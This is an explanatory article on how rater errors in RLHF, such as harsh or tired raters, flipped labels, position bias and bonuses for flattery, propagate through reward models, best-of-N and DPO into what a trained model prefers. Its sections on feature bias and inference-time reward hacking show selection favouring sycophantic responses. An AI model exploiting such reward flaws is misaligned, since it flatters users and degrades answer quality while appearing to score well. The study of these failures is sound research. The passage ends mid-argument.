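# Which kinds of evaluator corruption change what a comparison-trained AI prefers

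## How judgments become an AI's preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on judgments of its answers. A language model writes two or more responses to the same prompt, a rater judges which is better, and training makes responses of the favoured kind more likely. The rater may be a person or another AI model, called an AI judge. Developers use RLHF for qualities such as clarity, tone and helpfulness, where no automatic test of correctness exists. Judging answers also demands less of people than writing them. Lambert argues in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF that people can reliably tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one.

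Raters make mistakes, and some follow a pattern. A rater may judge every answer harshly, lose concentration by the end of a shift, or favor answers that flatter them. Some of these faults carry over into the trained model, while others cancel out along the way. To tell which, we have to trace the calculation from a single judgment to the finished model.

### Three responses to one prompt

Suppose a user asks how to descale a kettle. Response A gives complete and correct instructions. Response B is correct but leaves out the final rinse. Response C only advises the user to clean the kettle regularly. Let their true qualities be 2, 1 and 0, measured in logits. A logit is the natural logarithm of odds, so A's one-logit lead over B means that raters pick A over B with odds of 2.72 to 1. Each further logit multiplies the odds by 2.72. Only the gaps between qualities matter, so 12, 11 and 10 would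 describe the same three responses.

The usual bridge from qualities to choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It makes the chance that one response beats another depend only on the difference between their qualities $r_A$ and $r_B$:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

With a gap of 1, A beats B with probability 0.73, and B beats C with the same probability. The gap between A and C is 2, so A beats C with probability 0.88.

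So even raters with no systematic fault pick B over A about 27 times in 100. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) offer one explanation in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. They suppose that a rater adds a personal bias to the quality of each response and then picks the response with the larger total. If the difference between the two biases varies at random and follows a logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve) centred on zero, the choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. Because the curve is centred on zero, the model allows for raters who disagree with one another but not for raters who all lean the same way. Lambert, in *Lecture 2* of the same course, calls the model "a useful approximation, not a law of nature".

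### Scores and comparisons

Developers collect judgments in two formats. In the first, which *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) calls absolute feedback, the rater scores one response at a time on a fixed scale. In the second, relative feedback, the rater sees two responses and picks one, sometimes with the option of a tie. Raters who see a single response may miss subtle differences because they have nothing to compare it with. Seeing two responses makes raters more susceptible to irrelevant cues, such as which response came first or is longer, and can lead to circular preferences, where a rater prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

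The formats can also give conflicting results for the same responses. For *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), annotators scored two responses side by side from 1 to 7, and the researchers turned each pair of scores into a ranking. In 58% of 500 comparisons, the ranking was inconsistent with scores that annotators had given the responses one at a time. The researchers attribute this to people attending to different qualities when they can see another response.

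Training needs pairs of responses, one chosen and one rejected, and there are two ways to get them. The direct way is to ask for a comparison. For *PrivacyAlign* (2026), which concerns AI agents that handle sensitive information, people chose between two responses to each prompt. When AI judges later compared new responses, the researchers showed them each pair in both orders and averaged the scores, so that the order could not decide the outcome.

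The other way is to score each response separately and subtract. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, A wins by 1. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes using this method for LLM-jp-4, a Japanese and English language model. An AI judge scored four responses per prompt for helpfulness from 1 to 10, and the highest became the chosen response and the lowest the rejected one. The developers kept a pair only if the gap was at least 2 and the top score was above 6, so the selection depended on the level of the scores as well as the gap between them. In the kettle example, this procedure would pair A with C and drop B.

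Rules for building pairs can add a preference that no rater expressed. In *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), whose pairs also come from an AI judge's scores, the chosen response had to be longer than the rejected one. The LLM-jp-4 team instead excluded pairs whose lengths differed by a factor of more than 1.5. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) points out that in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset with scores from GPT-4, the chosen and rejected responses sometimes have the same score.

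Lambert reports that almost everyone then reduces the data to chosen and rejected, which discards how strongly raters preferred one answer, even when they have used a graded scale running from "much better" to "about the same". Meta's Llama 2 team tried to use the grades by requiring the score gap to be up to 3 points larger for pairs that raters had marked "significantly better", though Lambert notes that the team dropped this for Llama 3 because the gains shrank at scale. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object in *Beyond Binary Preferences* that such margins are guesses, and they estimate the boundaries between grades from the data instead.

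Developers can also train a model to predict the scores themselves, without using pairs. Researchers at NVIDIA collected both scores and pairwise preferences on the same responses for *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), the first comparison of the two approaches on matched data. A model trained to predict scores learns their level as well as the gaps between them, while one trained on pairs learns only the gaps.

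### The reward model

Raters cannot judge every response that an AI might write, so developers train a second model to stand in for them. This reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual construction: developers take a language model, remove the final layer, which predicts the next word, and put in its place a layer that produces one score. They then adjust the model to make this loss as small as possible on average over all the pairs:

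$$\text{loss}=-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}}),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of the Bradley–Terry probability of the recorded choice. A reward model that scores A and B equally has a loss of 0.69 whichever the rater chose. If it scores A one logit above B, the loss falls to 0.31 when the rater chose A but rises to 1.31 when the rater chose B. With 73 labels in 100 for A, the average is 0.58. Widening the gap to two logits raises the average to 0.67, because the increase in loss on the 27 labels for B outweighs the decrease on the 73 for A. The minority labels thus keep the model from overstating the gap, and the average is lowest at about one logit, the true gap.

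The loss does not set a zero point for the scores. Sun and colleagues prove that, given enough comparisons, the learned score approaches the true score up to an added constant. For that reason, the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a reward model as a proxy whose raw score has no absolute meaning, and recommends testing it on pairs it has not seen.

A response in a training set also typically appears in only one comparison, whereas a public leaderboard that Sun and colleagues describe used more than 1.7 million comparisons to rank 130 chatbots. The reward model therefore has to estimate its score from features that the response shares with others. If raters overrate a feature, such as length, the reward model also overrates it in responses that nobody has judged.

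### Three uses of the score

Suppose the untrained model writes C with probability 0.60, B with probability 0.30 and A with probability 0.10. Suppose also that the reward model has learned the true qualities.

The simplest use is best-of-N, in which the model writes N responses and the system keeps the one with the highest score. This doesn't change the model, though developers can then train it on the winners, a method Lambert covers as rejection sampling. The chance that A appears at least once is 0.34 in four responses and 0.81 in sixteen.

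The second use changes the model. In this role developers call the AI in training the policy, meaning the probability that it gives to each possible response. Training raises the average score of what the policy writes and subtracts a cost for moving away from the starting probabilities. The cost is a KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. Its purpose is to stop the policy from drifting into strange text where the reward model is unreliable. If $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty, the best possible policy has a simple form, which Liu and colleagues derive:

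$$\text{new probability}\;\propto\;\text{starting probability}\times e^{\,\text{score}/\tau}$$

The scores mostly determine the trained policy when the penalty is weak (small $\tau$), while a strong penalty keeps the policy close to where it started. A response with zero probability before training still has zero probability afterward.

| Response | True quality | Start | Best of 4 | Best of 16 | KL penalty, τ = 1 | KL penalty, τ = 0.25 |
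|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.81 | 0.34 | 0.95 |
| B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| C | 0 | 0.60 | 0.13 | <0.01 | 0.28 | <0.01 |

The third use does without a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), or DPO, solves the formula above for the score. The score is $\tau$ times the logarithm of the factor by which a response's probability has grown, plus a term that is the same for every response to the prompt. That term cancels when two responses are compared, so developers can put the rest into the Bradley–Terry loss and train the policy directly on pairs.

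Very few judgments can be enough to shape an AI's preferences. In an experiment for *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026), an AI judge compared each pair of responses twice, and the researchers kept the pairs on which the two verdicts agreed. Training a small model on 89 such pairs with DPO took under five minutes. In a blind evaluation on held-out prompts, the trained model won 18 comparisons, lost 2 and tied 4.

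### Two senses of "prefers"

"The AI prefers A" can mean that A has the highest learned score among the available responses (the argmax), or that the policy is more likely to write A than any other response. In the table, A is the argmax in every column, but B is the most common output under best-of-4 and under the stronger KL penalty because the starting model wrote B three times as often as A.

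DPO has the same gap built in. In the column for $\tau = 1$, A's probability has grown by a factor of 3.43 and B's by 1.26. The ratio of those factors is 2.72, or one logit, so the policy fits the raters' choices perfectly while still writing B more often than A. Real models behave similarly. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) found that most of the leading tuned models gave the preferred response the higher probability in fewer than 60% of pairs. The paper attributes this to DPO's difficulty in correcting even mild ranking errors in the starting model.

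A variant of best-of-N, analysed in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025), joins the two senses. It picks among the N draws at random, with weights proportional to $e^{\beta \times \text{score}}$. At $\beta = 0$ the scores have no influence, so the output is that of the starting model. As $\beta$ grows, the rule approaches plain best-of-N, where only the order of the scores counts. Sun and colleagues rely on this property of best-of-N when they argue that a reward model used for selection needs only to get the ranking right. A policy trained with a KL penalty also depends on the sizes of the gaps between scores, heavily when the penalty is weak. Errors that look minor in the reward model can then grow in the policy, a danger that *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) stresses.

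### Faulty raters and the claim under test

Evaluator corruption is any systematic or random departure of a rater's judgments from the quality they should report, whether or not anyone intends it. A harsh rater might mark every response down by one logit, so that A, B and C score 1, 0 and −1 instead of 2, 1 and 0. This is a level shift, which raises or lowers every score by the same amount and so preserves the order and the gaps. A tired rater stops reading closely and chooses nearly at random, so that A beats B perhaps 55 times in 100 instead of 73. A flattered rater sees a version of C that opens by praising the question and gives it a 3, which puts it ahead of A. This is a rank reversal, in which the rater judges the worse of two responses to be the better.

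The claim that level shifts don't change which response scores highest, but rank reversals do, holds only under certain conditions. A level shift leaves the top response in place if the rater is equally harsh on both responses and no later step, such as a minimum score, depends on the absolute scores. A rank reversal changes the top response only if it involves that response and persists across raters. If a rater swaps B and C, A stays on top. An isolated vote for B over A isn't enough either, since such votes occur 27 times in 100 under the Bradley–Terry model anyway.

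The tired rater fits neither half, because A keeps the highest score, but if every gap shrinks to a fifth of its true size, a policy trained with $\tau = 1$ still writes C more than half the time.

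## Theory for one rater: what cancels, weakens or reverses a preference

Several faults, like the tired rater's, keep the order of the responses but change the gaps between their scores. A little algebra separates these faults from the harmless ones and from those that reverse preferences. Each corruption is a rule that turns a response's true quality $r$ into the score $s$ that the rater in effect gives it. If one rater judges both responses on the same occasion, the rater prefers A to B with probability $\sigma(s_A-s_B)$, and a reward model with enough data learns $s$ instead of $r$.

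The table applies six such rules to the kettle responses. In the last column, the policy starts with probability one third for each response and trains with $\tau=1$, so the percentages reflect only the scores.

| Corruption | Scores of A, B, C | A beats B | Trained policy: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 1, 0 | 73% | 67%, 24%, 9% |
| Level shift of −1 | 1, 0, −1 | 73% | 67%, 24%, 9% |
| Scores halved | 1, 0.5, 0 | 62% | 51%, 31%, 19% |
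| Scores squared | 4, 1, 0 | 95% | 94%, 5%, 2% |
| Ceiling at 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 50% | 42%, 42%, 16% |
| 20% of labels flipped at random | 1.04, 0.52, 0 | 64% | 51%, 31%, 18% |
| Bonus for compliments | 2, 1.6, 2.4 | 60% | 32%, 21%, 47% |

### Level shifts cancel

A harsh rater who takes one logit off every response has $s=r+c$ with $c=-1$. The constant drops out of the comparison:

$$s_A-s_B=(r_A+c)-(r_B+c)=r_A-r_B$$

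Harsh and lenient raters therefore choose A with the same probability. For the same reason, three dangerous answers spaced one logit apart would produce the same labels as three safe answers with the same spacing.

The constant also drops out of the policy. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the starting probability of response $y$, the trained probability is

$$\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{(r(y)+c)/\tau}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_0(y')\,e^{(r(y')+c)/\tau}}=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\tau}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_0(y')\,e^{r(y')/\tau}}$$

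because the factor $e^{c/\tau}$ appears once above the line and in every term below it.

The shift can differ between prompts and still cancel. Suppose a rater takes one logit off every answer to a prompt about kettles and three off every answer to a prompt about tax law. The rater only compares answers to the same prompt, so the shift cancels in each comparison. *Direct Preference Optimization* shows more generally that two reward functions imply the same preferences and the same best policy if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt.

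That argument assumes raters compare answers to the same prompt. Sun and colleagues recommend also comparing answers to different prompts, since these tend to differ more in quality and raters make fewer errors when the difference is large. A rater's harshness about tax law would then affect the labels. A flexible reward model could still fit it as a constant for each tax prompt, which does no harm. A less flexible one might learn to penalize something in the answers, such as legal vocabulary, and that penalty would affect the policy.

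A level shift can also make training less stable. The *Direct Preference Optimization* paper notes that a term depending only on the prompt does not change the best policy, but that training updates can be noisy if it is not subtracted. Earlier teams therefore subtracted the score of a human-written answer.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) treat the problem more generally in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They work out which changes to a reward function would leave a given kind of data the same, and which would leave the resulting behavior the same. A kind of data is good enough for a task if every change that leaves the data the same also leaves the behavior in that task the same. They study an agent that takes a sequence of actions, of which a single response is the simplest case. When a rater follows the Bradley–Terry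 model and compares whole sequences, unlimited data determine the total reward of each sequence up to one constant.

The constant no longer cancels if the rater can also compare a stretch of behavior with an empty one, whose reward is zero by definition. A harsh enough rater would prefer the empty stretch to response C, and that harshness would affect the learned reward. Fixed cut-offs have a similar effect, as do shifts between raters or occasions.

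### Stretching and compression

A rater who gives quality half as much weight has $s=r/2$. A is still the most common output, but its share falls from 67% to 51%, while C's doubles. With the starting probabilities of the earlier example (0.10, 0.30 and 0.60 for A, B and C), halving the scores changes the most common output from B, at 38% with accurate scores, to C, at 44%.

Since the policy depends only on score divided by $\tau$, halving every score has the same effect as doubling the KL penalty. A developer who adjusts $\tau$ until the outputs look right will correct for the compression without knowing about it. But a single $\tau$ can't correct for compression that varies. If a rater is attentive to recipes but knows little about tax law, each subject needs a different $\tau$.

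Stretching, the opposite fault, is most extreme when the rater picks A over B every time. No finite gap then fits the data best, because a wider gap always fits slightly better. *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia, 2020) gives the exact condition for a best fit to exist, which fails, for instance, when one option beats others and never loses. Some inconsistency is therefore useful. Skalse and colleagues prove that noisy comparisons of the Bradley–Terry kind constrain the reward more tightly than error-free ones. The rate at which B beats A shows how far apart they are, while error-free comparisons show only which is better.

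Compression also slows training. The usual training method has the policy write several responses, scores them, and raises the probability of those that score above average. If the scores barely differ, each update is tiny. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures this with reward variance, the variance of the scores across the responses the policy is likely to write. The paper proves a lower limit on the time any given improvement takes, which scales as the variance to the power −1/3. Halving all scores divides the variance by four, so this minimum time rises by a factor of about 1.6.

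Developers can undo a uniform compression by rescaling the scores. Uneven compression is harder to spot. A rater might give about 7 out of 10 to every competent answer and save the low marks for gibberish. Once the policy stops writing gibberish, it learns almost nothing more from this rater, even if scores that differ by hundredths of a point rank the competent answers correctly. Razin and colleagues prove that for any starting policy, some reward model ranks every pair correctly yet trains the policy arbitrarily slowly. Another gets almost every pair wrong but trains it quickly, because it scores a single good response far above all the others. The proof covers a simplified policy in which training can adjust each response's probability separately.

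Their experiment suggests that the effect carries over to real language models. They used an existing reward model as the true standard of quality and labeled pairs of responses with it. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of these pairs, and made a sixth by squeezing the true scores together without changing their order. After putting all six models' scores on a common scale, they used each to train the same 2.8-billion-parameter model. The sixth ranked every pair correctly but had a reward variance of only 0.11. The other five ranked 59% to 66% of the policy's own responses correctly, with variances from 0.31 to 0.63. True quality rose much more slowly under the perfect ranker than under less accurate models.

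Across the runs, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true quality after one pass through the data, while accuracy on the policy's own responses correlated at −0.28. The negative sign is partly due to the inclusion of a reward model that ranked responses perfectly but whose rewards were deliberately squeezed close together, and the researchers warn that the negative correlation won't hold in general. Accuracy mattered more as training went on, because quality under the inaccurate models levelled off sooner and could then fall.

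Best-of-N avoids these problems because it uses only the order of the scores. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfect ranker is always optimal for best-of-N.

Compression can even help when the scores are unreliable. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, trained a small model with several transformations of the same reward model's scores. One subtracted the running mean and divided by the standard deviation. Another rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1, using the lowest and highest seen so far. Both are linear rescalings, which keep the order of the responses at any given moment. But after one pass through the data, the model trained with the first beat the starting model in 0.03% of comparisons on a standard benchmark that corrects for length, and the model trained with the second did so in 67%. This is probably because limiting scores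 to a range of 1 makes the gaps between them smaller, which gives the KL penalty more weight. Consistent with this, raising the penalty tenfold lowered the reward model's scores but improved the win rate.

### Curved distortions

Raters may also distort the size of quality differences. A rater who is overly impressed by excellence exaggerates the differences among the best responses, as squaring does in the table. One who has little room left at the top of the scale compresses them. The responses stay in the same order as long as higher quality always gets a higher score. The scores then meet the standard that Sun and colleagues call order consistency, which requires the learned scores of any two responses to differ in the same direction as their true qualities.

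That is enough for best-of-N, but with a KL penalty, order alone gives a weaker guarantee. In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove that if the learned scores have the right order, the trained policy is better on average than the starting one. This assumes that the starting policy can write every response and that some responses are better than others. The size of the improvement depends on the gaps between the scores. Squaring the scores gives A 94% of the output, while a rater with nearly flat scores would leave it close to 33%.

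A ceiling breaks the strict order. If the rater's scale stops at 1, A and B both score 1, so comparisons between them tie and best-of-N chooses arbitrarily. That is a loss here because A is better. Fu and colleagues found a ceiling useful in a different situation, where very high scores no longer reflected quality. Capping the reward at 5 during training reduced the damage caused by optimizing the policy for those scores.

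Even a strictly increasing distortion can reverse a preference when outcomes are uncertain. An AI agent may not know what its action will lead to, and a model may commit to an approach before it can tell how good the answer will be. Suppose a cautious approach always produces quality 5, and an ambitious one produces 0 or 9 with equal probability. The cautious approach is better on average, 5 to 4.5. If the rater's scores are the squares of these qualities, the rater still ranks the three outcomes correctly, but the averages become 25 and 40.5, so training favors the ambitious approach.

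A ceiling has the opposite effect. If the ambitious approach now produces 0 or 11, for an average of 5.5, it should win. But a ceiling of 8 lowers its average score to 4, so the cautious approach wins instead.

Adding a constant and multiplying by a positive number are the only distortions that preserve every preference between uncertain prospects. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved this in the 1940s. Skalse and colleagues restate it for reward functions and conclude that error-free comparisons, which reveal only the order of sure outcomes, aren't enough to find the best policy in an environment where outcomes depend partly on chance. Order consistency is therefore a safer standard for a chatbot that picks the best of sixteen finished answers than for an agent that takes risks.

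### Random label flips

Now suppose that a slip of the finger or a data error turns each recorded preference into its opposite with probability $\varepsilon$. If the rater truly prefers A with probability $p$, a label for A arises in two ways. Either the rater preferred A and the label survived, or the rater preferred B and the label flipped. The chance of a label for A is therefore

$$p'=(1-\varepsilon)p+\varepsilon(1-p)=(1-2\varepsilon)p+\varepsilon$$

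Subtracting one half from both sides gives

$$p'-\tfrac12=(1-2\varepsilon)\left(p-\tfrac12\right)$$

If the flip rate $\varepsilon$ is below one half, the factor $1-2\varepsilon$ is positive, so most labels still favor A, but by a smaller margin. At one half the labels carry no information, and above it most of them favor B. A 20% flip rate reduces A's wins over B from 73 in 100 to 64.

With the smaller margin, it takes more labels to tell a real majority from chance. The number needed grows roughly with one over the square of the margin, so 20% flips require about 2.8 times as many labels and 40% flips require 25 times as many.

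Uniform flips also shrink large gaps more than small ones, so they most weaken the evidence that a very bad answer is very bad. Even a response that would otherwise always lose wins 20% of its recorded comparisons, so no gap can appear larger than 1.39 logits. A true gap of 1 appears as 0.57, a gap of 2 as 0.99, and a gap of 5 as 1.36.

The shrunken gaps no longer add up. A leads B by 0.57 and B leads C by 0.57, but A leads C by 0.99 instead of 1.14. No set of three scores can reproduce all three gaps, so the fitted scores can only approximate them. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that fitting the Bradley–Terry model minimizes the average mismatch between actual and fitted preference probabilities, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data.

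If the rater compares all pairs equally often, the compromise is harmless: the scores come out at 1.04, 0.52 and 0, about half their original values. Uneven sampling can change the order. Suppose six responses have true qualities 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. The rater compares each of the lower five with its neighbors, but compares the best response only with the worst. With no flips, the fit recovers every quality exactly. With 20% flips, each one-point gap between neighbors shrinks to 0.57, which puts the response of quality 4 at 2.28 and the response of quality 3 at 1.71. The best response gets 1.36 from its only comparison and drops to third place. The better response still wins most comparisons in every pair sampled, and the flip rate is the same throughout. The order changes because the best response is measured across a single large gap and the others across several small ones. Developers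 who pair the highest-scoring response with the lowest, as LLM-jp-4's developers did, collect many comparisons across large gaps.

Noothigattu and colleagues prove that a fitted model of this type can override the majority even on a pair the rater compared, because fitting a strong preference on one pair can mean going against a weak majority on another. They also show that adding a label for A over B never lowers A's fitted score relative to any other response, and never raises B's. Flipped labels can therefore move a score too far, but only in the direction of the flip.

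The majority argument also requires a flip rate below one half on every pair, which a low average rate does not guarantee. Suppose flips affect 60% of the labels on A against B and no other labels. The average over the three pairs is again 20%, but A now beats B only 45 times in 100. If the rater compares all pairs equally often, A still narrowly has the highest fitted score, because it does better against C than B does. A loses the lead if the flip rate on A against B is 66%, or anything above 50% if the data contain no comparisons with C.

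Flip rates that vary between pairs can be harmless. Sun and colleagues assume that raters make more errors when two responses are close in quality, but never do worse than a coin toss. Under that assumption, the majority label is right on every pair with a real difference. The harm comes from a rater who is reliably wrong about a particular kind of pair.

### A loss function that tolerates flips

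The standard loss is sensitive to flipped labels because it is large for confident errors. If a reward model scores A five logits above B, the loss is about 5 when B is labeled better and almost zero when A is. A few flipped labels on clear-cut pairs can therefore change the scores a lot.

Nishimori and colleagues replace it with a symmetric loss, one for which the cost of a label and the cost of its opposite always add up to the same constant. An example is $1/(1+e^{z})$, where $z$ is the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. The two costs add up to 1. If a reward model has an average loss of $L$ on clean labels, its average loss on flipped labels is

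$$(1-\varepsilon)L+\varepsilon(1-L)=(1-2\varepsilon)L+\varepsilon$$

This is the label-flip formula again. As long as $\varepsilon$ is below one half, the reward model with the lowest loss on clean labels also has the lowest loss on flipped ones.

To test this, the researchers trained reward models on 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits, with the larger digit counting as the better one. Without added flips, the standard loss and the symmetric loss above reached similar accuracy, 90% and 91%. At a flip rate of 30%, accuracy fell to 66% with the standard loss and 81% with the symmetric one, and at 40% it fell to 58% and 69%. Most labels are still correct at both rates, so the drop should be much smaller with unlimited data. But a network that sees the same 10,000 pairs a hundred times can memorize individual flips. The researchers also report an advantage for symmetric losses in training language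 models.

However, a symmetric loss reliably recovers only the order of the responses, not the sizes of the gaps between them, which a policy with a KL penalty depends on. The proof also assumes that the flip rate is the same for every pair. The researchers name this as a limitation, since raters confuse similar responses more often than distinct ones.

### Favoring the response shown first

Some raters lean toward whichever response they see first. Suppose this bias adds $d$ logits to the first response. A then beats B with probability $\sigma(1+d)$ when A comes first and $\sigma(1-d)$ when B does. For $d=2$ these probabilities are 0.95 and 0.27, so if a developer always shows B first, the rater will choose B, the worse response, about 73% of the time.

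Showing the pair in random order corrects the direction of the result. A's overall chance of winning becomes the average of the two probabilities, 0.61. This average exceeds one half whenever A is the better response, however large $d$ is, because each response comes first half the time and gets the same advantage from it. But A's lead shrinks from 1 logit to 0.45. Averaging scores from both orders works better than averaging choices, because A leads by $1+d$ in one order and $1-d$ in the other, which average to exactly 1.

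Nishimori and colleagues prove a matching result for flipped labels. Even if labels flip more often when the first response is better than when the second is, a reward model's average loss is the same as under a single, averaged flip rate. As a real-world example, they suggest an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's output to GPT-3.5's, whatever its quality. Their guarantee doesn't cover this case, because the proof requires flip rates below one half and this annotator flips every label when GPT-3.5 wrote the better response. Randomizing the order of the responses wouldn't help, since the annotator prefers GPT-4's response wherever it appears on the screen.

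### Bias toward a feature of the response

A rater's weakness for something in the response itself, such as its length, its tone or its author, has the form $s=r+wf$. Here $f$ is the amount of the feature and $w$ is how much the rater overvalues each unit of it. The rater puts B ahead of A when

$$w\,(f_B-f_A)>r_A-r_B$$

that is, when the bonus for the extra feature exceeds the real difference in quality.

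Suppose the feature is compliments to the user. A has none, B has one and C has four, and the rater adds 0.6 logits for each, so the scores become 2, 1.6 and 2.4. A still beats B, because B's bonus of 0.6 is smaller than the one-logit gap in quality. But C gains 2.4, more than the two logits separating it from A, and moves from last place to first. Each pair has its own threshold. C overtakes B once $w$ exceeds 0.33 and overtakes A above 0.5, while B overtakes A only above 1. An auditor who tested the rater only on A and B would find the correct majority and might conclude that compliments do no harm.

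With the starting probabilities from the earlier example, training on these scores raises C's share of the output from 60% to 75%. Average quality falls from 0.50 to 0.34, so the user would have been better off with the untrained model.

The harm depends on what else the model can write. If it can produce A's instructions with four compliments added, that response scores 4.4, higher than any response above, and the user gets good instructions with unwanted flattery. A feature bias does the most harm when the feature replaces quality, such as when compliments are easy to write and correct instructions aren't.

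The danger also grows with the strength of selection. Suppose the flattering version of C is rare. The model writes it 1% of the time, a plain version of C with no compliments 59%, B 30% and A 10%. The average true quality of the response that best-of-N picks then rises and falls:

| Responses drawn (N) | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average true quality of the pick | 0.50 | 1.17 | 1.55 | 1.05 | 0.15 |

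At first, more draws make A more likely to appear. Later, they make the flattering C more likely to appear, which wins whenever it does. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value. They prove that for best-of-N and similar methods, true quality changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger. It can rise and then fall, as it does here, fall and then rise, rise throughout, or fall throughout. They propose choosing N near the peak, which requires some measurements of true quality.

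Checking the scores on sampled pairs would hardly reveal the problem. If an auditor draws pairs from the starting model, the scores rank the worse response higher in only 0.8% of them, the pairs that match the flattering C with A or B. Yet selecting by these scores still produces the worst response more than nine times out of ten at N = 256. An auditor would do better to inspect the highest-scoring responses, because selection and training will favor them.

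### Which reversals change the top choice

A rank reversal changes the argmax only if it lifts another response above the best available one, so swapping B and C leaves A on top. The policy still changes. In the table, C's share of the output rises from 9% to 24%, and B's falls by the same amount.

The swap is harmless only when A is among the responses drawn. With the earlier starting probabilities, four draws fail to produce A in 66% of cases, leaving only B and C as candidates. As a result, the swap makes best-of-4 return C 65% of the time instead of 13%, and the average quality of its pick drops from 1.21 to 0.70.

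## Theory for several raters and fixed cut-offs: when a level shift matters

A uniform level shift cancels if one rater judges both responses on the same occasion. It can change what the AI system learns if developers pair scores from different people or keep only the responses above a fixed score, or if the system acts in ways that change how its rater scores.

### Scores from different raters

Suppose one rater scores A, another scores B, and A's rater is harsher by 1.5 logits. A gets 0.5 and B gets 1, so B wins the pair although A is better. If $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the severities of the two raters, the recorded gap is

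$$s_A-s_B=(r_A-r_B)-(h_A-h_B)$$

The order of A and B reverses when A's rater is harsher than B's by more than the difference in quality. The same 1.5-logit difference in harshness would not reverse A and C, whose qualities differ by 2. The formula also covers a single rater who scores A on a strict day and B on a lenient one.

If raters are assigned to responses at random, severity helps A as often as it hurts. A trails by 0.5 when the more severe rater scores it and leads by 2.5 when that rater scores B, so its average lead is 1, the true gap. A model trained to predict the scores themselves could therefore still learn the right order. But if the developer records only which response was chosen and which was rejected, A wins under one assignment and B under the other, so the labels show no overall preference.

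With many raters, some preference for A usually remains. If severities follow a bell curve and the scores contain no other error, A gets the higher score in 76% of pairs with B when the standard deviation is 1 logit, and in 64% when it is 2 logits. When raters are assigned at random, differences in severity therefore have an effect similar to random label flips, which weaken a preference without reversing it.

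Assigning raters to answers in a pattern is more dangerous than assigning them at random. If the strictest raters score the longest answers, long answers get lower scores, and a reward model will learn to penalize length even though no rater dislikes length.

### Correcting for severity

The simplest remedy is to pair only scores that the same rater gave on the same occasion. If that isn't possible, both raters can score some of the same responses. Suppose A's rater gives a shared response −0.3 and B's rater gives it 1.2. The severity gap is then 1.5, and adding it to A's score restores A's lead.

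One shared response is rarely enough, because scores contain random error. If that error has a standard deviation of 1 logit, an estimate from one shared response has a standard deviation of 1.41 logits, almost as large as the gap. With 25 shared responses, it falls to 0.28 logits. The correction also assumes that the rater is as harsh on A as on the shared responses.

Centring needs no shared responses. The developer subtracts each rater's average score from all of that rater's scores. If a rater of severity $h$ receives responses with an average quality of $m$, the centred score is

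$$(r-h)-(m-h)=r-m$$

Centring removes the rater's severity, but it makes the score depend on the other responses the rater received. Suppose the responses given to A's rater have an average quality of 1.8, and those given to B's rater average 0.5. The centred scores are 0.2 for A and 0.5 for B, so B wins, even if the two raters were equally harsh. Centring reverses a pair like this when the batches differ in average quality by more than the two responses do.

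With random assignment, the batches' average quality gets closer to equal as the batches get larger. If quality varies with a standard deviation of 1 logit and each rater scores four responses, the difference between two batch averages has a standard deviation of 0.71 logits. With a hundred responses each, it is 0.14. If a rater's severity changes from day to day, each day needs a separate average, which makes the batches smaller.

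Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, doubt that such corrections work well in practice, because people's scales differ in more complicated ways than by a constant, and there are often too few scores per person to estimate even a constant. They quote John Langford, program chair of the machine learning conference ICML in 2012, whose team tried normalizing reviewers' scores and "generally found it significantly harmful".

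### Ratings or rankings

A common remedy is to ignore the scores and use only each rater's ranking of the responses. This removes the effects of severity, stretching and any other distortion that preserves the order. But if each rater has seen only one response, there are no rankings to use. Wang and Shah prove that the scores still contain usable information, even if each rater's scale is arbitrary.

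In Wang and Shah's basic case, two raters each score one of two items, assigned at random. Each rater's scale is an unknown function. An adversary may choose both functions, but each must give a better item a higher score. Picking the item with the higher score can then be no better than guessing. If the true values lie between 0 and 1 and one rater adds 1 to everything, that rater's item always gets the higher score, but it is the better item only half the time. They prove that every fixed rule does no better than a coin toss in at least one case.

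A rule that involves chance can do better. To see why, call the two scales $f_1$ and $f_2$ and add up A's leads under the two possible assignments:

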